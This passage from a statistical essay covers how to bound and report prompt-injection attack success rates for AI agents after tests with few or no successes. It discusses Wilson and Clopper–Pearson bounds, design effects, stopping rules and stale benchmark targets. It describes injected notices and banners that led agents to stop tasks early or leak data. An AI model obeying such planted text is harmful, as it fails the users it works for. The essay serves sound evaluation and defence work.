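where $z$ is 1.96. For 140 trials this gives 2.67%. *NetInjectBench* (2026), a test of agents that manage computer networks, uses the method for a defense that checks each action against a policy. The agent took no unsafe actions in 240 attack scenarios, so the Wilson upper limit is 1.58%. Clopper–Pearson would give 1.53%, and the one-sided bound is 1.24%. The choice of method makes little difference here, and the zero is more convincing because an undefended model took unsafe actions in 82.5% of attack scenarios.

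Statisticians often criticise Clopper–Pearson as too cautious. Brown and colleagues call it "wastefully conservative" unless a guarantee of at least 95% coverage is essential. This criticism matters little at zero successes, where the Clopper–Pearson upper limit for 140 trials is slightly lower than Wilson's.

### What a Bayesian analysis adds

A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, a description of which true rates seemed likely before the test, and updates it with the results. One common choice, the uniform prior, treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. Another, the Jeffreys prior, gives more weight to rates near the two extremes. For zero successes in 140 trials, the upper ends of the two-sided 95% intervals are:

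| Method | Upper end |
|---|---|
| Textbook (Wald) | 0% |
| Bayesian, Jeffreys prior | 1.78% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 2.58% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 2.60% |
| Wilson | 2.67% |

The Jeffreys figure stands out because its prior puts a lot of weight on very low rates. Brown and colleagues found that the Jeffreys upper limit at zero successes is too low to be reliable, and replaced it with the Clopper–Pearson limit, $1 - 0.025^{1/n}$.

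Winkler and colleagues object to both priors because each gives a 50% chance that the true rate is above 50%, which nobody would believe about a new dye. They prefer a prior based on real knowledge. For example, if a doctor expected the new dye to be about as risky as the old one, and was 95% sure that its risk was below 0.75%, the upper bound after zero events in 167 patients would be 0.11% instead of 1.8%.

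Most of that reduction comes from the doctor's prior rather than from the 167 patients. Relying on the prior is reasonable when similar dyes have a long record. Someone testing an agent has less to go on, because models and attacks change quickly. A company that expects its own agent to be safe could also choose a prior that makes almost any clean test look reassuring. It therefore makes sense to publish the Clopper–Pearson or Wilson limit alongside any Bayesian one.

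### What the bound does not mean

After 140 failed attacks, the best estimate of the success rate is zero, and the 2.6% bound is near the top of the plausible range. The bound mainly reflects the size of the test. An agent with no successful attacks in 40 trials has a one-sided bound of 7.2%, while one with 10 successful attacks in 1,000 trials has a bound of about 1.7%, even though the first agent could easily be the safer of the two.

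The 95% describes the method. If many teams ran such tests and calculated a bound each time, at least 95% of the bounds would be above the true rate. This doesn't mean there is a 95% probability that the true rate is below any particular bound. Bowyer and colleagues note that people often confuse confidence intervals with Bayesian credible intervals, which do give a probability about the true rate but require a prior. Neither kind of interval gives the probability that an agent is "safe", which also depends on how low a rate someone considers safe.

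Treating the bound as an estimate can lead to bad decisions, even when the aim is to be cautious. Winkler and colleagues give the example of Smith's newborn daughter, Casey, the first baby to test positive in a screening program for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 babies had correctly tested negative. Using the rule-of-three bound as the false-positive rate gave her a 1.8% chance of having the disorder, while a Bayesian estimate of that rate, informed by medical experts, gave 5.3%. Casey did have the disorder, and the bound made it look less likely. A company would face the same problem with a filter that raised its first alarm after scanning thousands of harmless web pages. If staff assumed the highest plausible rate of false alarms, they might dismiss a real attack.

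A clean result also doesn't show how far above zero the true rate is. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in repeated samples of a language model's answers to a single prompt. One run produced no harmful answers, so Clopper–Pearson could give only zero as the lower limit. The paper's alternative method searches for harmful answers and adds up the probabilities the model assigns to the ones it finds. The total can't exceed the true rate, so it proves that some risk exists even when ordinary sampling rarely reveals it. But the search uses the model's internal workings, which outside testers can't see in a commercial agent, and it covers only one prompt at a time.

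### Risk over many exposures

If each of $m$ exposures to an attack has an independent probability $p$ of success, then

$$P(\text{at least one success}) = 1 - (1-p)^m$$

If the true attack-success rate is 2.6% per exposure, the probability of at least one success in 100 exposures is about 93%, compared with about 10% if the rate is 0.1%. An exposure is one encounter with an attack like those in the test, not one visit to a web page, so the employee would need to know how often attacks occur to estimate the monthly risk.

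The 93% is a worst case because it assumes a true rate at the top of the interval. A Bayesian prediction averages over all the plausible rates instead. With the uniform prior and 140 clean trials, the predicted chance of at least one success in the next 100 exposures is

$$\frac{100}{100 + 140 + 1} \approx 41\%$$

With the Jeffreys prior, it is about 24%, so there is too little evidence to tell whether an attacker with 100 chances is more likely to succeed or fail.

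The formula also assumes that every exposure carries the same risk. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) lets the risk vary between cases and finds that a model can look robust on one attempt but become much riskier when an attacker makes many attempts.

According to *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, adding rule-of-three bounds from several tests compounds their pessimism. Suppose a team tests the staff website and the company's email system 140 times each and sees no successes. Adding the two one-sided bounds gives 4.2%, but both true rates would have to be at their limits. If they were, the chance of seeing no successes in either test would be only 0.25%, not 5%.

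### How many clean trials are enough?

To find the number of clean trials needed for a chosen bound, solve the same equation for $n$:

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}$$

rounded up. A one-sided bound of 5% takes 59 trials, 1% takes 299, 0.1% takes 2,995 and 0.01% takes 29,956. Each tenfold reduction in the bound needs about ten times as many trials. A team that wanted to limit the risk over 100 exposures to 10% would need about 2,840 clean trials, roughly twenty times as many as Saban ran.

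These numbers apply only if the team sees no successes, which it can't guarantee. If the true rate were 0.5%, a test of 299 attacks would have no successes only about 22% of the time. With one success, the team would need 473 trials to get the bound below 1%.

Measuring a low rate takes far more trials than showing that it is below some limit. *Binomial confidence intervals for rare events* (McGrath and Burke, 2021) defines the margin of error as a share of the rate, because a margin of four percentage points is useless for a rate of 0.1%. The paper calculates that estimating a rate of 1% to within 0.4 percentage points takes about 2,400 to 3,300 trials, depending on the method. Estimating a rate of 0.1% with the same relative margin, 0.04 points, takes about 24,000 to 34,000.

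Comparing two agents also takes many trials. Kaur calculates that a one-sided test would need about 3,679 trials of each agent to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the attack success rate from 1% to 0.5%. The true rates of two agents with no successful attacks in 140 trials each could easily differ by that much.

Someone still has to decide what rate is acceptable. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, find that none of the major AI regulatory frameworks, including the EU's AI Act, sets a numerical limit. In aviation, a safety-critical function such as flight control must have a failure probability of no more than one in a billion per hour of operation. By the rule of three, showing this through testing alone would take about three billion hours without a failure. Aviation standards also require developers to document and check every stage of software development.

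Levy and Perl want regulators to choose an acceptable failure rate and then check a system's upper bound against it. This would stop a company from deciding, after seeing its result, that 2.6% is good enough. But the statistical tools they propose treat failures as random events and don't measure resistance to deliberate attacks, so a regulator would need a different test for prompt injection.

### How much should a clean result change your mind?

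A bound shows which rates remain plausible, but not how strongly a result favors one rate over another. Kaur measures this with a likelihood ratio, which compares the probability of the result under two possible rates. For an unacceptable rate $p_u$ and a lower, acceptable rate $p_s$, the ratio for a clean result is

$$\Lambda_0 = \left(\frac{1-p_u}{1-p_s}\right)^n$$

The new odds of the unacceptable rate are the prior odds multiplied by the ratio $\Lambda_0$, so a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged and a ratio of 0.1 cuts them to a tenth. In most of Kaur's examples, the acceptable rate is half the unacceptable one.

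| Unacceptable rate | Chance of a clean result at that rate, 140 trials | Likelihood ratio, 140 trials | Chance of a clean result at that rate, 520 trials | Likelihood ratio, 520 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 24% | 0.49 | 0.5% | 0.07 |
| 0.1% | 87% | 0.93 | 59% | 0.77 |
| 0.01% | 99% | 0.99 | 95% | 0.97 |

Kaur uses 520 trials because that is the size of AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests. The 140-trial columns apply the same formulas to a test the size of Saban's. Zero successes in 140 trials halves the odds that the true rate is 1% rather than 0.5%, but barely changes the odds that it is 0.1% rather than 0.05%.

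Kaur uses "false certification" to mean the chance that an agent with an unacceptable attack-success rate passes the test. This is different from the chance that an agent that passed has an unacceptable rate. An agent with a 1% rate has a 24% chance of completing 140 trials without a successful attack. But if someone initially thought the rate was equally likely to be 1% or 0.5%, that result would leave a 33% chance that it is 1%.

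How much evidence to require depends on how harmful a mistake would be. If approving an unsafe agent would be 100 times as harmful as an unnecessary delay, and the two rates being compared seem equally likely at first, Kaur's rule requires a likelihood ratio of 0.01. That takes 915 clean trials when the unacceptable rate is 1%, and 9,204 when it is 0.1%. Kaur calculates that if the unacceptable rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000, even 100,000 clean trials can't halve the odds that it is the true rate. The only options then are a better way of finding failures or another kind of evidence.

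### A clean result against a single failure

People often assume that one failure says more than any number of clean trials. Kaur argues that this depends on the rates under comparison, and calculates the unacceptable rate at which a clean test and a test with exactly one failure carry equally strong evidence:

$$p^{\times} \approx \frac{\ln(1/r)}{2n(1-r)}$$

Here $r$ is the acceptable rate divided by the unacceptable one. With $r = 0.5$, the crossing point is about 0.13% for 520 trials and 0.5% for 140. The single failure is stronger evidence than the clean result below this point and weaker evidence above it.

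Kaur is right that at a rate of 1%, a clean run of 520 trials carries 1.4 times as much evidence as one failure, but this is easy to misread because at that rate both results favor the safer agent. In 520 trials, an agent with a 1% rate would fail about five times, and one with a 0.5% rate between two and three times, so a single failure is fewer than we would expect from either. One failure favors the lower rate by a factor of about 7, and a clean run favors it by a factor of about 14.

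A failure counts against the agent only below twice the crossing point, or about 0.27% for 520 trials, as Kaur also notes. The clean result therefore counts for the agent more strongly than the failure counts against it only between about 0.13% and 0.27%. This is much narrower than the claim that a clean test generally outweighs a failure.

The comparison also applies only to questions about how often attacks succeed, not whether they can succeed at all. One confirmed and repeatable case is enough to show that the agent can send the staff number to an attacker, but no number of failed attacks can prove that it never will.

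### Testing the assumptions

All these calculations assume independent trials, but Saban's episodes reuse a small number of tasks, which weakens the evidence. The calculations also apply only to successes the scorer can detect.

Kaur's likelihood ratios also depend on how strong the attacks are. In the general version of the formula, $p_u$ and $p_s$ become the rates at which a given testing method would succeed against a vulnerable agent and an acceptable one. If a skilled team would break a vulnerable agent 90% of the time and an acceptable one 10% of the time, a single failed attempt cuts the odds of vulnerability to a ninth of what they were. But if the attacks are so weak that a vulnerable agent would resist them as reliably as an acceptable one, the ratio is 1 no matter how many trials the team runs.

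Saban's preferred explanation for his result is that the models had learned to reject wording like his. If he is right, an agent vulnerable to unfamiliar wording could also have passed all 140 episodes, so passing them would be very weak evidence against that vulnerability. Kaur recommends measuring a method's success rate on a model known to have the weakness, but Saban's positive control doesn't provide that rate.

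The attacks in the test also need to represent the attacks the bound is meant to cover. Kaur shows that without an assumption linking the test to real use, a clean test puts no upper limit on the rate in real use, because harmful cases could be rare in the test and common outside it. Saban's hand-written attacks are not a random sample of real attacks. His 2.6% is therefore a limit for more episodes like his own, and the next false notice on the staff website may not resemble them.

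## How many independent trials does a test contain?

The bound for a test with no successes assumes that every trial is independent. Suppose there are 100 possible false notices for the staff website, and the agent always obeys one particular notice and always ignores the other 99. Its true attack success rate (ASR) is 1%. A team that picks 50 notices at random and runs each ten times has a 50% chance of leaving out the one that works. If the team leaves it out, it will see no successes in 500 episodes and calculate a one-sided 95% bound of 0.6%, which is below the true rate.

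The test counts as only 50 independent trials, because repeating a notice could only confirm the result of its first run. With 50 trials, the upper bound on the attack-success rate is 5.8%.

Real agents are less consistent than this, but episodes that share a template, task, website or model still tend to succeed or fail together. An agent that ignores a pop-up on the leave form will probably also ignore a version of it that asks for a different number. If the harness cuts off the bottom of a page, every attack placed there will fail.

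### The design effect

Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect. *Observed intra-cluster correlation coefficients in a cluster survey sample of patient encounters*, a study of visits to Australian family doctors, defines it as the variance of a result from grouped data divided by the variance from a simple random sample of the same size. For groups of $m$ episodes with correlation $r$,

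$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (m-1)r, \qquad n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)r}$$

where $n_{\text{eff}}$ is the effective sample size, the number of independent trials that would carry as much information. The correlation $r$ is the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between groups rather than within them. If $r$ is 0, every episode is independent. If it is 1, all the episodes in a group have the same result, and the group counts as one trial.

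Suppose 140 episodes fall into 14 groups of ten and $r$ is 0.5. The design effect is $1 + 9 \times 0.5 = 5.5$, so the episodes are worth about 25 independent trials. The one-sided bound after no successes rises from 2.1% to about 11%. (Saban's 140 episodes do not divide this neatly. The leave request alone accounts for at least 36 of them.)

Kaur warns that putting the effective sample size into the usual bound gives only a rough approximation. Kaur prefers a beta-binomial model, which gives each group its own success rate. The table applies both methods to 14 groups of ten with no successes.

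| Correlation $r$ | Effective sample size | Bound from effective sample size | Beta-binomial bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 140 | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| 0.1 | 74 | 4.0% | 3.0% |
| 0.5 | 25 | 11.1% | 7.2% |
| 1 | 14 | 19.3% | 19.3% |

The methods disagree noticeably at 0.5, but both give a bound more than three times as high as the one for independent trials.

Adding episodes to the same groups soon stops helping. A group of any size counts as at most $1/r$ independent trials, so with $r = 0.5$ the 14 groups together count as at most 28.

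Even a small correlation matters when the groups are large. *A platform trial design for preventive vaccines against Marburg virus* uses figures from an Ebola vaccine trial in Guinea, where groups averaged about 80 people and $r$ was about 0.05. It puts the design effect at about 4, so a Marburg trial would need 600 recorded events to get as much information as 150 independent ones. The formula gives a design effect of nearly 5, which would make the 600 events equivalent to about 120 independent ones.

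### Choosing a correlation after no successes

A team can't estimate $r$ when every outcome is zero, because there is no variation to divide between and within groups. Standard methods for grouped data fail for the same reason.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, brought one of these methods, clustered standard errors, from the social sciences to language-model testing. If $s_{i,c}$ is the score on question $i$ in group $c$ and $\bar{s}$ is the average score, then

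$$SE_{\text{clustered}} = \sqrt{SE^2 + \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_c \sum_i \sum_{j \ne i} (s_{i,c}-\bar{s})(s_{j,c}-\bar{s})}$$

where $SE$ is the ordinary standard error. The sum compares every pair of results within a group. If they tend to fall on the same side of the average, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, the clustered standard error was about three times the ordinary one. Researchers can now calculate it with software such as *evalci* (2026).

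When no attack succeeds, however, every score equals the average, so the clustered standard error is zero too. Another method, the bootstrap, repeatedly resamples the results to see how much the average varies. Dinu and Zeba (2026), in *CORTEX*, resample whole scenarios to keep related attempts together. They note that identical results still produce an interval of zero width, which is not evidence of zero uncertainty.

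Clustered standard errors are also unreliable in small tests that have some successes. Bowyer and colleagues simulated grouped tests with 3 to 100 questions, and of the methods they compared, only a Bayesian beta-binomial model had the right coverage at every size. The model gives a usable upper limit even when there are no successes, but that limit depends on the correlation assumed in the prior. The parameter $d$ sets how much the groups differ, and the correlation $r$ is $1/(d+1)$. The prior for $d$ has a mean of 1, which corresponds to $r = 0.5$.

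The alternative is to borrow a correlation from other data. Miller's figures allow a rough estimate, because the design effect is the squared ratio of the clustered standard error to the ordinary one. Solving the formula for $r$ gives about 0.5 for DROP, 0.1 for RACE-H (another reading test), and 0.3 for MGSM, which asks each mathematics question in ten languages. With MGSM's value, 140 episodes in groups of ten would count as about 40 independent trials, and the approximate bound would be 7%.

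Those correlations are for correct answers to questions, and successful attacks may be more or less strongly correlated. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) measures this kind of correlation using repeated agent runs, which are more similar to attack tests. The best estimate would probably come from running the same attacks on a model against which they sometimes succeed. In Saban's single-step tests on older models, almost all the successes came from one family of attack, which suggests that results within a family can be strongly correlated.

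*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) tested jailbreaks built from a common set of techniques, and measured how similar two jailbreaks were by the techniques they shared rather than by their outcomes. Its effective sample size gives weight only to jailbreaks with some chance of success, so when none works, the paper uses the rule of three. A team could instead give every attack equal weight, though sharing a technique does not prove that two attacks will succeed or fail together.

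If a team has no good estimate of $r$, it can publish its bound for several values. *Differential associations of the timing and amount of social media use* surveyed students at ten institutions in Pakistan but had no record of which institution each student attended. The researchers recalculated their intervals with assumed correlations of 0.01 and 0.02, which made the standard errors 16% and 31% larger.

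### Three targets of inference

How much the grouping matters depends on what the team wants to learn.

| Question | What the team needs more of | Do repeated runs help? |
|---|---|---|
| How often do these attacks work on these tasks? | Runs of each scenario | Yes |
| How often would these attacks work on new tasks? | Different tasks | Only a little |
| How often would new attacks work? | Independently created attacks | Only a little |

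If the team cares only about the scenarios it tested, it doesn't need the design effect. The ordinary bound on their average risk is valid as long as the team runs each scenario equally often and one run doesn't affect another. This is because a test whose scenarios differ in risk is less likely to show zero successful attacks than a test where every scenario has the average risk. The 0.6% bound held for the 50 notices the team tested but not for all 100.

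For new tasks, repeated runs soon stop being useful. Miller treats the questions in a test as a sample from a much larger set. With $n$ questions and $K$ runs of each, the variance of the average score is

$$\frac{\text{variance between questions} + \text{average variance between runs}/K}{n}$$

Repeated runs shrink only the second term. If the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0% to 100% across questions, running each question four times instead of once halves the variance, and no number of runs can reduce it by more than two-thirds. Doubling the number of questions and running each once would also halve the variance, with half as many runs in total.

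Repeats add even less information at temperature zero, which makes a model's output as predictable as possible. Saban used this setting where the model supported it, so rerunning an episode would often have produced the same result. But he rarely repeated a combination of task and attack, so most of the overlap in his study comes from using different attacks on the same few tasks.

Testing a wide range of tasks may not show how well an agent resists new attacks. Saban wrote all the templates himself, and they may share weaknesses that another attacker's would not. If we treat one author's attacks as a single group with a correlation of 0.1, 140 episodes are equivalent to about nine independent trials, and the upper bound on the attack success rate is about 27%. The correlation is a guess, and running more episodes from the same author would not let us estimate it.

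*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) analyses 30,859 agent runs and separates the variation due to models, tasks, benchmarks and scaffolds (the software around the model). Adding tasks does not always make an evaluation more reliable, because the main source of uncertainty may be something other than the tasks.

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) attributes about 59% of the random variance in safety scores to models doing relatively well on some benchmarks and badly on others. The reliability of the models' scores across benchmarks and scaffolds was 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. Doubling the number of scaffolds and tripling the number of benchmarks would raise it only to an estimated 0.51. The 0.25 is very imprecise, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.88, because the study tested just five models.

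### What pooling hides

Saban's pooled bound of 2.1% applies to a mix of two models, but each user's agent runs on only one. The bounds for the separate models are higher, at 3.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 (82 episodes) and 5.0% for GPT-5.4 (58 episodes). An average rate of 2.1% could mean that attacks never work on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and work about 5% of the time on GPT-5.4.

Pooling can also hide large differences between attacks. *The Framing Gap* (2026) tested ten classes of attack on a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, with 20 trials of each. One class succeeded in 70% of trials and several never succeeded. The paper lists three sources of variation in an ASR, including the wording of the attack, and notes that a Wilson interval captures only one of them. It therefore uses pooled rates only to describe its results.

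An average near zero can include a scenario where the attack always works. If the team with the 50 notices had included the dangerous one, its pooled ASR would have been 10/500, or 2%, even though an attacker who used that notice would succeed every time. Publishing the result for each scenario would make this obvious.

When some scenarios have more runs than others, the team also has to choose between averaging over attempts and averaging over scenarios. Suppose one notice fails in all 90 of its runs and another succeeds in 5 of 10. The ASR is 5% over attempts (5/100) but 25% over scenarios (the average of 0% and 50%). Dinu and Zeba define both and use the average over attempts as their headline figure. Averaging over attempts makes sense if the number of runs reflects how often users meet each scenario, but the number usually reflects the testers' budget. Running every scenario equally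 often makes the two averages the same.

Readers also need to know what counts as one trial. Kaur gives an example from Anthropic's report on Claude 2, in which 4 of 328 prompts produced output flagged as harmful. The testers sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in total, but reported only the number of prompts with a harmful response. The harm rate per response, which matters more to users, is therefore unknown.

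When an expert sends an agent a hundred attacks and bases each one on the response to the last, Kaur counts the whole sequence as one trial. A second trial would have to start again with a different expert or random seed, without using anything learned in the first.

### Stopping rules

Teams often decide how long to test while the results are coming in. Saban, for example, added phases during testing to try stronger attacks. Extending a test this way doesn't necessarily invalidate a bound on the attack-success rate calculated from zero successes.

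*Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical methods, explains why with a bettor who gambles against a hypothesis in a game that is fair if the hypothesis is true. Suppose the hypothesis is that the ASR is at least 1%. The bettor's money grows by a factor of $1/0.99$ after each failed attack and drops to zero if an attack succeeds. After 299 failures in a row, the money has grown twentyfold. *CELEUS* (2026) gives the general rule that a team can reject the hypothesis as soon as the money reaches 20 times the original stake, with at most a 5% chance of ever rejecting a true hypothesis. The ordinary one-sided bound also requires 299 trials, so checking after every episode requires no extra trials here.

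The guarantee fails if the team discards a success and starts again. If the team can run a 140-trial test up to three times and publish only a clean run, an agent with a true ASR of 1% will pass 57% of the time instead of 24%. Saban reran Phase 8 after a bug fix, and the new run replaced one that contained a success. One success in 140 trials would raise the one-sided bound from 2.1% to 3.3%, so a team that repeats part of a test should publish both runs.

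Other stopping rules depend on precision. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) recommends stopping a test once the interval is narrow enough for the decision at hand. It uses Bayesian methods, on the grounds that their conclusions don't depend on why testing stopped. But it warns that the results may be unreliable if the team chooses later cases in response to earlier ones, or if the model changes during the test. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* adds that Bayes factors, which compare the evidence for two hypotheses, are unaffected by the stopping rule only under certain conditions.

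Testers looking for weaknesses often choose their next case based on what they have just seen. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) extends the betting approach to such tests, so testers don't have to fix the cases or the stopping point in advance.

None of these methods turns repeats into new evidence. The bettor's game is fair only if each attack has at least a 1% chance of success, given the results so far. In the test of 50 notices, once a notice had failed, its nine repeats were certain to fail too, so the bettor would have won 450 of the 500 bets without risk.

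## What should be done when a test's target is out of date?

Safety tests also go out of date. A stale target is something a test depends on that has changed or disappeared since the test was written. For example, a team might write a task in which the agent looks up how many days of leave an employee has left, and store 18 as the correct answer. If someone later resets the staff website's data and the page shows 12, the stored answer is stale and the scorer will mark every correct answer wrong.

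Four kinds of stale target matter for attack tests, and each distorts the results differently.

| What has changed | On the staff website | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| The expected answer | The scorer expects 18 days but the page shows 12 | Benign utility looks too low, while the attack success rate (ASR) may still be right |
| The website | A new layout takes the agent past the false notice without showing it | The ASR looks too low because the agent never sees the attack |
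| The model | The provider has withdrawn the model that used to obey the notice | Nobody can repeat the old result or use that model as a positive control |
| The attacks | Newer models have learned to refuse the notice's wording | The ASR is right for this notice but a poor guide to new ones |

A team can correct a stored answer in minutes. It can't bring back a withdrawn model, or make a familiar attack unfamiliar again.

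### The bank task

One task in Saban's Phase 6 asked the agent to read a balance from a mock bank's dashboard. The scorer expected $12,450, but the page showed $8,432.67. According to Saban, the two figures stopped matching at some point during the phase. He had built the site himself, so no outside company had changed it. The expected balance was a separate copy of a number on the page, and nothing in the harness kept the two in sync.

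In Phase 6, the harness recorded only one success against each model. Both came on this task, from a banner claiming the task was already complete. Saban read the two episodes and found that the agent had declared itself finished without entering any balance.

The table shows how dropping the task changes his headline figure. The upper limits use the same two-sided method as his 2.60%. The table also gives the figures for only the episodes that included an attack.

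| | All episodes | Upper limit | Attacked episodes only | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the bank task | 2/158 (1.27%) | 4.49% | 2/152 (1.32%) | 4.67% |
| Without it | 0/140 | 2.60% | 0/136 | 2.68% |

Saban's reason for the exclusion is that the wrong balance contaminates the task's scores. An agent that correctly reads $8,432.67 gets no credit, so the task can't measure benign utility or utility under attack. The wrong balance could in principle distort the attack results too. If a harness uses task failure as evidence that an agent stopped early, it would count the banner attack as successful even when the agent entered the right balance and then stopped.

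But that did not happen in these two episodes. Neither agent entered a balance, so neither would have passed even if the scorer had the correct answer. The stale number affects whether an agent gets credit for the user's task, not whether it obeyed the banner. Saban also notes that both models could read the balance correctly, so the task was within their ability. The two attack successes should therefore count towards the ASR, even though the task's utility scores should be discarded.

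A better argument for leaving the task out is that it may not belong in a multi-step figure. The agent only has to read a number and report it, and Saban compares the two failures to those he saw on single-step tasks. But he doesn't give this as his reason, and he includes the task when he reports a multi-step rate of 2/158. Messages of this kind were also the older models' main weakness on single-step tasks. Because Saban never ran those tasks on the newer models, the bank task is his best evidence on whether they share the weakness, and dropping it would hide that evidence. The banner worked both times on the bank task, but failed in all four Phase 6 episodes that involved the other two tasks.

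Saban calls the exclusion "conservative against our headline finding". Researchers normally call a choice conservative when it works against their own conclusion, but this one helps his, because it lowers the ASR to zero and cuts the upper limit by about 40%. He is right that even 4.49% is far below the 25% to 98% that earlier studies reported, so he could have led with the higher figure without weakening that comparison much. He writes that he discloses both figures in the abstract, but only 0/140 appears there. The 2/158 is in the introduction and an appendix.

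### The success that disappeared

A recorded success dropped out when Saban reran Phase 8, as also happened with the bank task. In all, his harness recorded three successes by hand-written attacks against the newer models in Phases 6 to 9. All three came from the same kind of message, and none is included in the 0/140. If the first run of Phase 8 had 24 episodes, like the second, counting every episode would give 3/182, or 1.6%, with an upper limit of about 4.7%.

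These numbers are still low, and an agent that stops early does less damage than one that leaks a staff number. The employee would have to notice that the leave request never went in. But three successes of one kind suggest a specific weakness that a zero would give no reason to look for.

The way Saban checked his data may have contributed. He read every recorded success but only a sample of the failed attacks, so he was more likely to find a fault in a task where an attack succeeded than in one where every attack failed. The faults may be real, but removing only those found this way will tend to lower the ASR.

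### Choosing a remedy

The most informative remedy is to repair the task and run it again. Saban repaired it in version 0.4 of his harness, which reads the displayed balance from the page, but he did not rerun the earlier phases. He estimates that an episode costs roughly $0.10 to $0.50 and takes 30 to 60 seconds, so rerunning the 18 bank episodes would have cost at most about $9 and taken at most 18 minutes.

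Some of Saban's attacks change what the page displays, so a scorer that reads the correct answer from the page would count the attacker's number as correct. It would be safer for the harness to set the balance before each episode and give the same value to the page and the scorer.

A single rerun can also miss a real weakness. If a banner works half the time, one rerun has a 50% chance of showing no success. A team that wants to know whether an earlier success was a fluke should repeat that episode many times. Twenty repeats of the banner episode would have cost no more than $10 per model. If the attack never worked in those repeats, the one-sided upper bound on its success rate for that model would be about 14%, which is still not very reassuring but is much lower than the bound from one run.

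When a rerun is impossible, the team can score the task and the attack separately. For the bank task, this means recording utility as missing and keeping both attack results. This works only if the harness stores the two outcomes separately, as Saban's does. A capability-conditioned rate would make the attack score depend on the task score again, because it counts only episodes scored as task successes. With the wrong balance in the scorer, every correct bank episode would be scored as a failure and excluded.

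Excluding the task is reasonable if the team fixed the exclusion rule beforehand. For example, the team could run every task without an attack, compare the stored answer with the page, and drop any task where the two differ before looking at the attack results. This rule might well have removed the bank task, but it would also have removed stale tasks on which every attack failed, so the exclusions would not depend on the outcome. Excluding tasks does lose evidence, and for a stale balance the loss is unnecessary because the attack results are still usable.

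Publishing both figures takes no extra work and is compatible with any of these choices. *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (2026), which covers a smaller version of WebArena, is a good model. Its reviewers keep the original score beside the corrected one and record the rule and evidence behind each correction. They give the most weight to the state of the environment and the least to the agent's own account of what it did. However, they review only runs that the scorer marked as failures, so their corrections can raise an agent's score but never lower it. An audit of attack results needs to sample both successes and failures.

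The sensible headline result for the bank task would have been 2/158, or 2/152 counting only attacked episodes, with 0/140 reported separately for tasks with valid answers.

### How other benchmarks deal with decay

Tasks on live websites go out of date quickly, so a team can't assume that last year's tasks still work. *WebCanvas* (2024) re-examined 780 tasks from Mind2Web, a 2023 collection of tasks on real websites, and found that 96 of them (12%) had expired. In *An Illusion of Progress?*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) sampled 650 Mind2Web tasks and judged 47% to be invalid or to have outdated reference solutions. Comparing the two figures doesn't show how fast tasks expire, because *WebCanvas* left out tasks that mentioned specific dates, and an outdated solution does not always make a task impossible.

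Xue and colleagues responded with Online-Mind2Web, a set of 300 tasks on 136 live websites, and promised to replace any task that stopped working with one of similar difficulty. The dataset's page, *Online Mind2Web*, lists a 2025 update that replaced 36 tasks. The maintainers added a date to each new task's ID so readers can tell which version an agent attempted. Replacing tasks keeps the benchmark close to the real web, but it can also change an agent's score. Similar difficulty is harder to judge for attacks than for ordinary tasks, because a small change in the page can determine whether the agent reads the planted text.

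OSWorld's maintainers repaired their benchmark. XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) describes how about ten people spent roughly two months fixing more than 300 reported problems. The team had already spent over 400 hours checking the tasks before the first release, 15 months earlier. Some websites had begun to block automated visitors, one had removed the export button that a task required, and some booking tasks had become impossible because no dates were available. Other faults had nothing to do with age, such as vague instructions and scripts that rejected correct answers.

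XLANG Lab says it mostly changed the scoring scripts and edited the task descriptions only when necessary, to keep scores comparable. But Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, reviewed the benchmark and wrote that the update changed most of the instructions. About another 10% have changed since. Epoch AI warns that such corrections can look like progress by the models, because they make impossible tasks possible. It also found that about 10% of the tasks still had serious errors and about 10% relied on live data from the internet.

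Many safety tests, including RedTeamCUA and OS-Harm, run on OSWorld, so repairs to it can affect their results. Repairing a page can raise the attack success rate as well as benign utility if more agents then reach the planted text. The same agent could therefore look less safe on the repaired version.

*OSWorld 2.0* (2026) replaces the old tasks with 108 much longer ones and uses 31 self-hosted websites to avoid changing layouts and anti-bot checks. The old tasks had also become too easy for the best agents. Claude Opus 4.8 scores over 83% on OSWorld-Verified but fully completes only 20.6% of the new tasks. Self-hosting prevents outside changes from affecting the test, but a self-hosted site can still stop matching its own answer key, as Saban's bank page did. *OSWorld 2.0* therefore had two people complete each task, and ran several leading agents on it to look for correct solutions that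 the scorer would reject.

WebArena has faulty tasks even though its websites are frozen copies, which should not decay. *WebChoreArena* (2025) examined 229 WebArena tasks that three leading agents had all failed, and found that about 134 had mistakes in the task or answer (75) or in the scoring (59). Other teams have made private repairs. *Surfer 2* (2025), for example, reports that the developers of one web agent corrected 71 tasks. If every team fixes a different set of tasks, their scores are no longer comparable, even though they are reported under the same benchmark name. XLANG Lab saw the same thing happen to OSWorld and blames incentives, since a team that finds a fault gains nothing by reporting it.

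*WebArena Verified* is an attempt at a shared repair. It audited all 812 tasks and replaced loose text matching with stricter comparisons, which cut wrongly failed runs by about 11% for the one agent tested. According to ServiceNow's documentation, the software tracks versions by giving each task a revision number and each result checksums, which are short codes that change if anyone alters the tasks or the scorer. It also saves the traffic between the browser and the website, so a team can correct an answer later and rescore old runs without repeating them.

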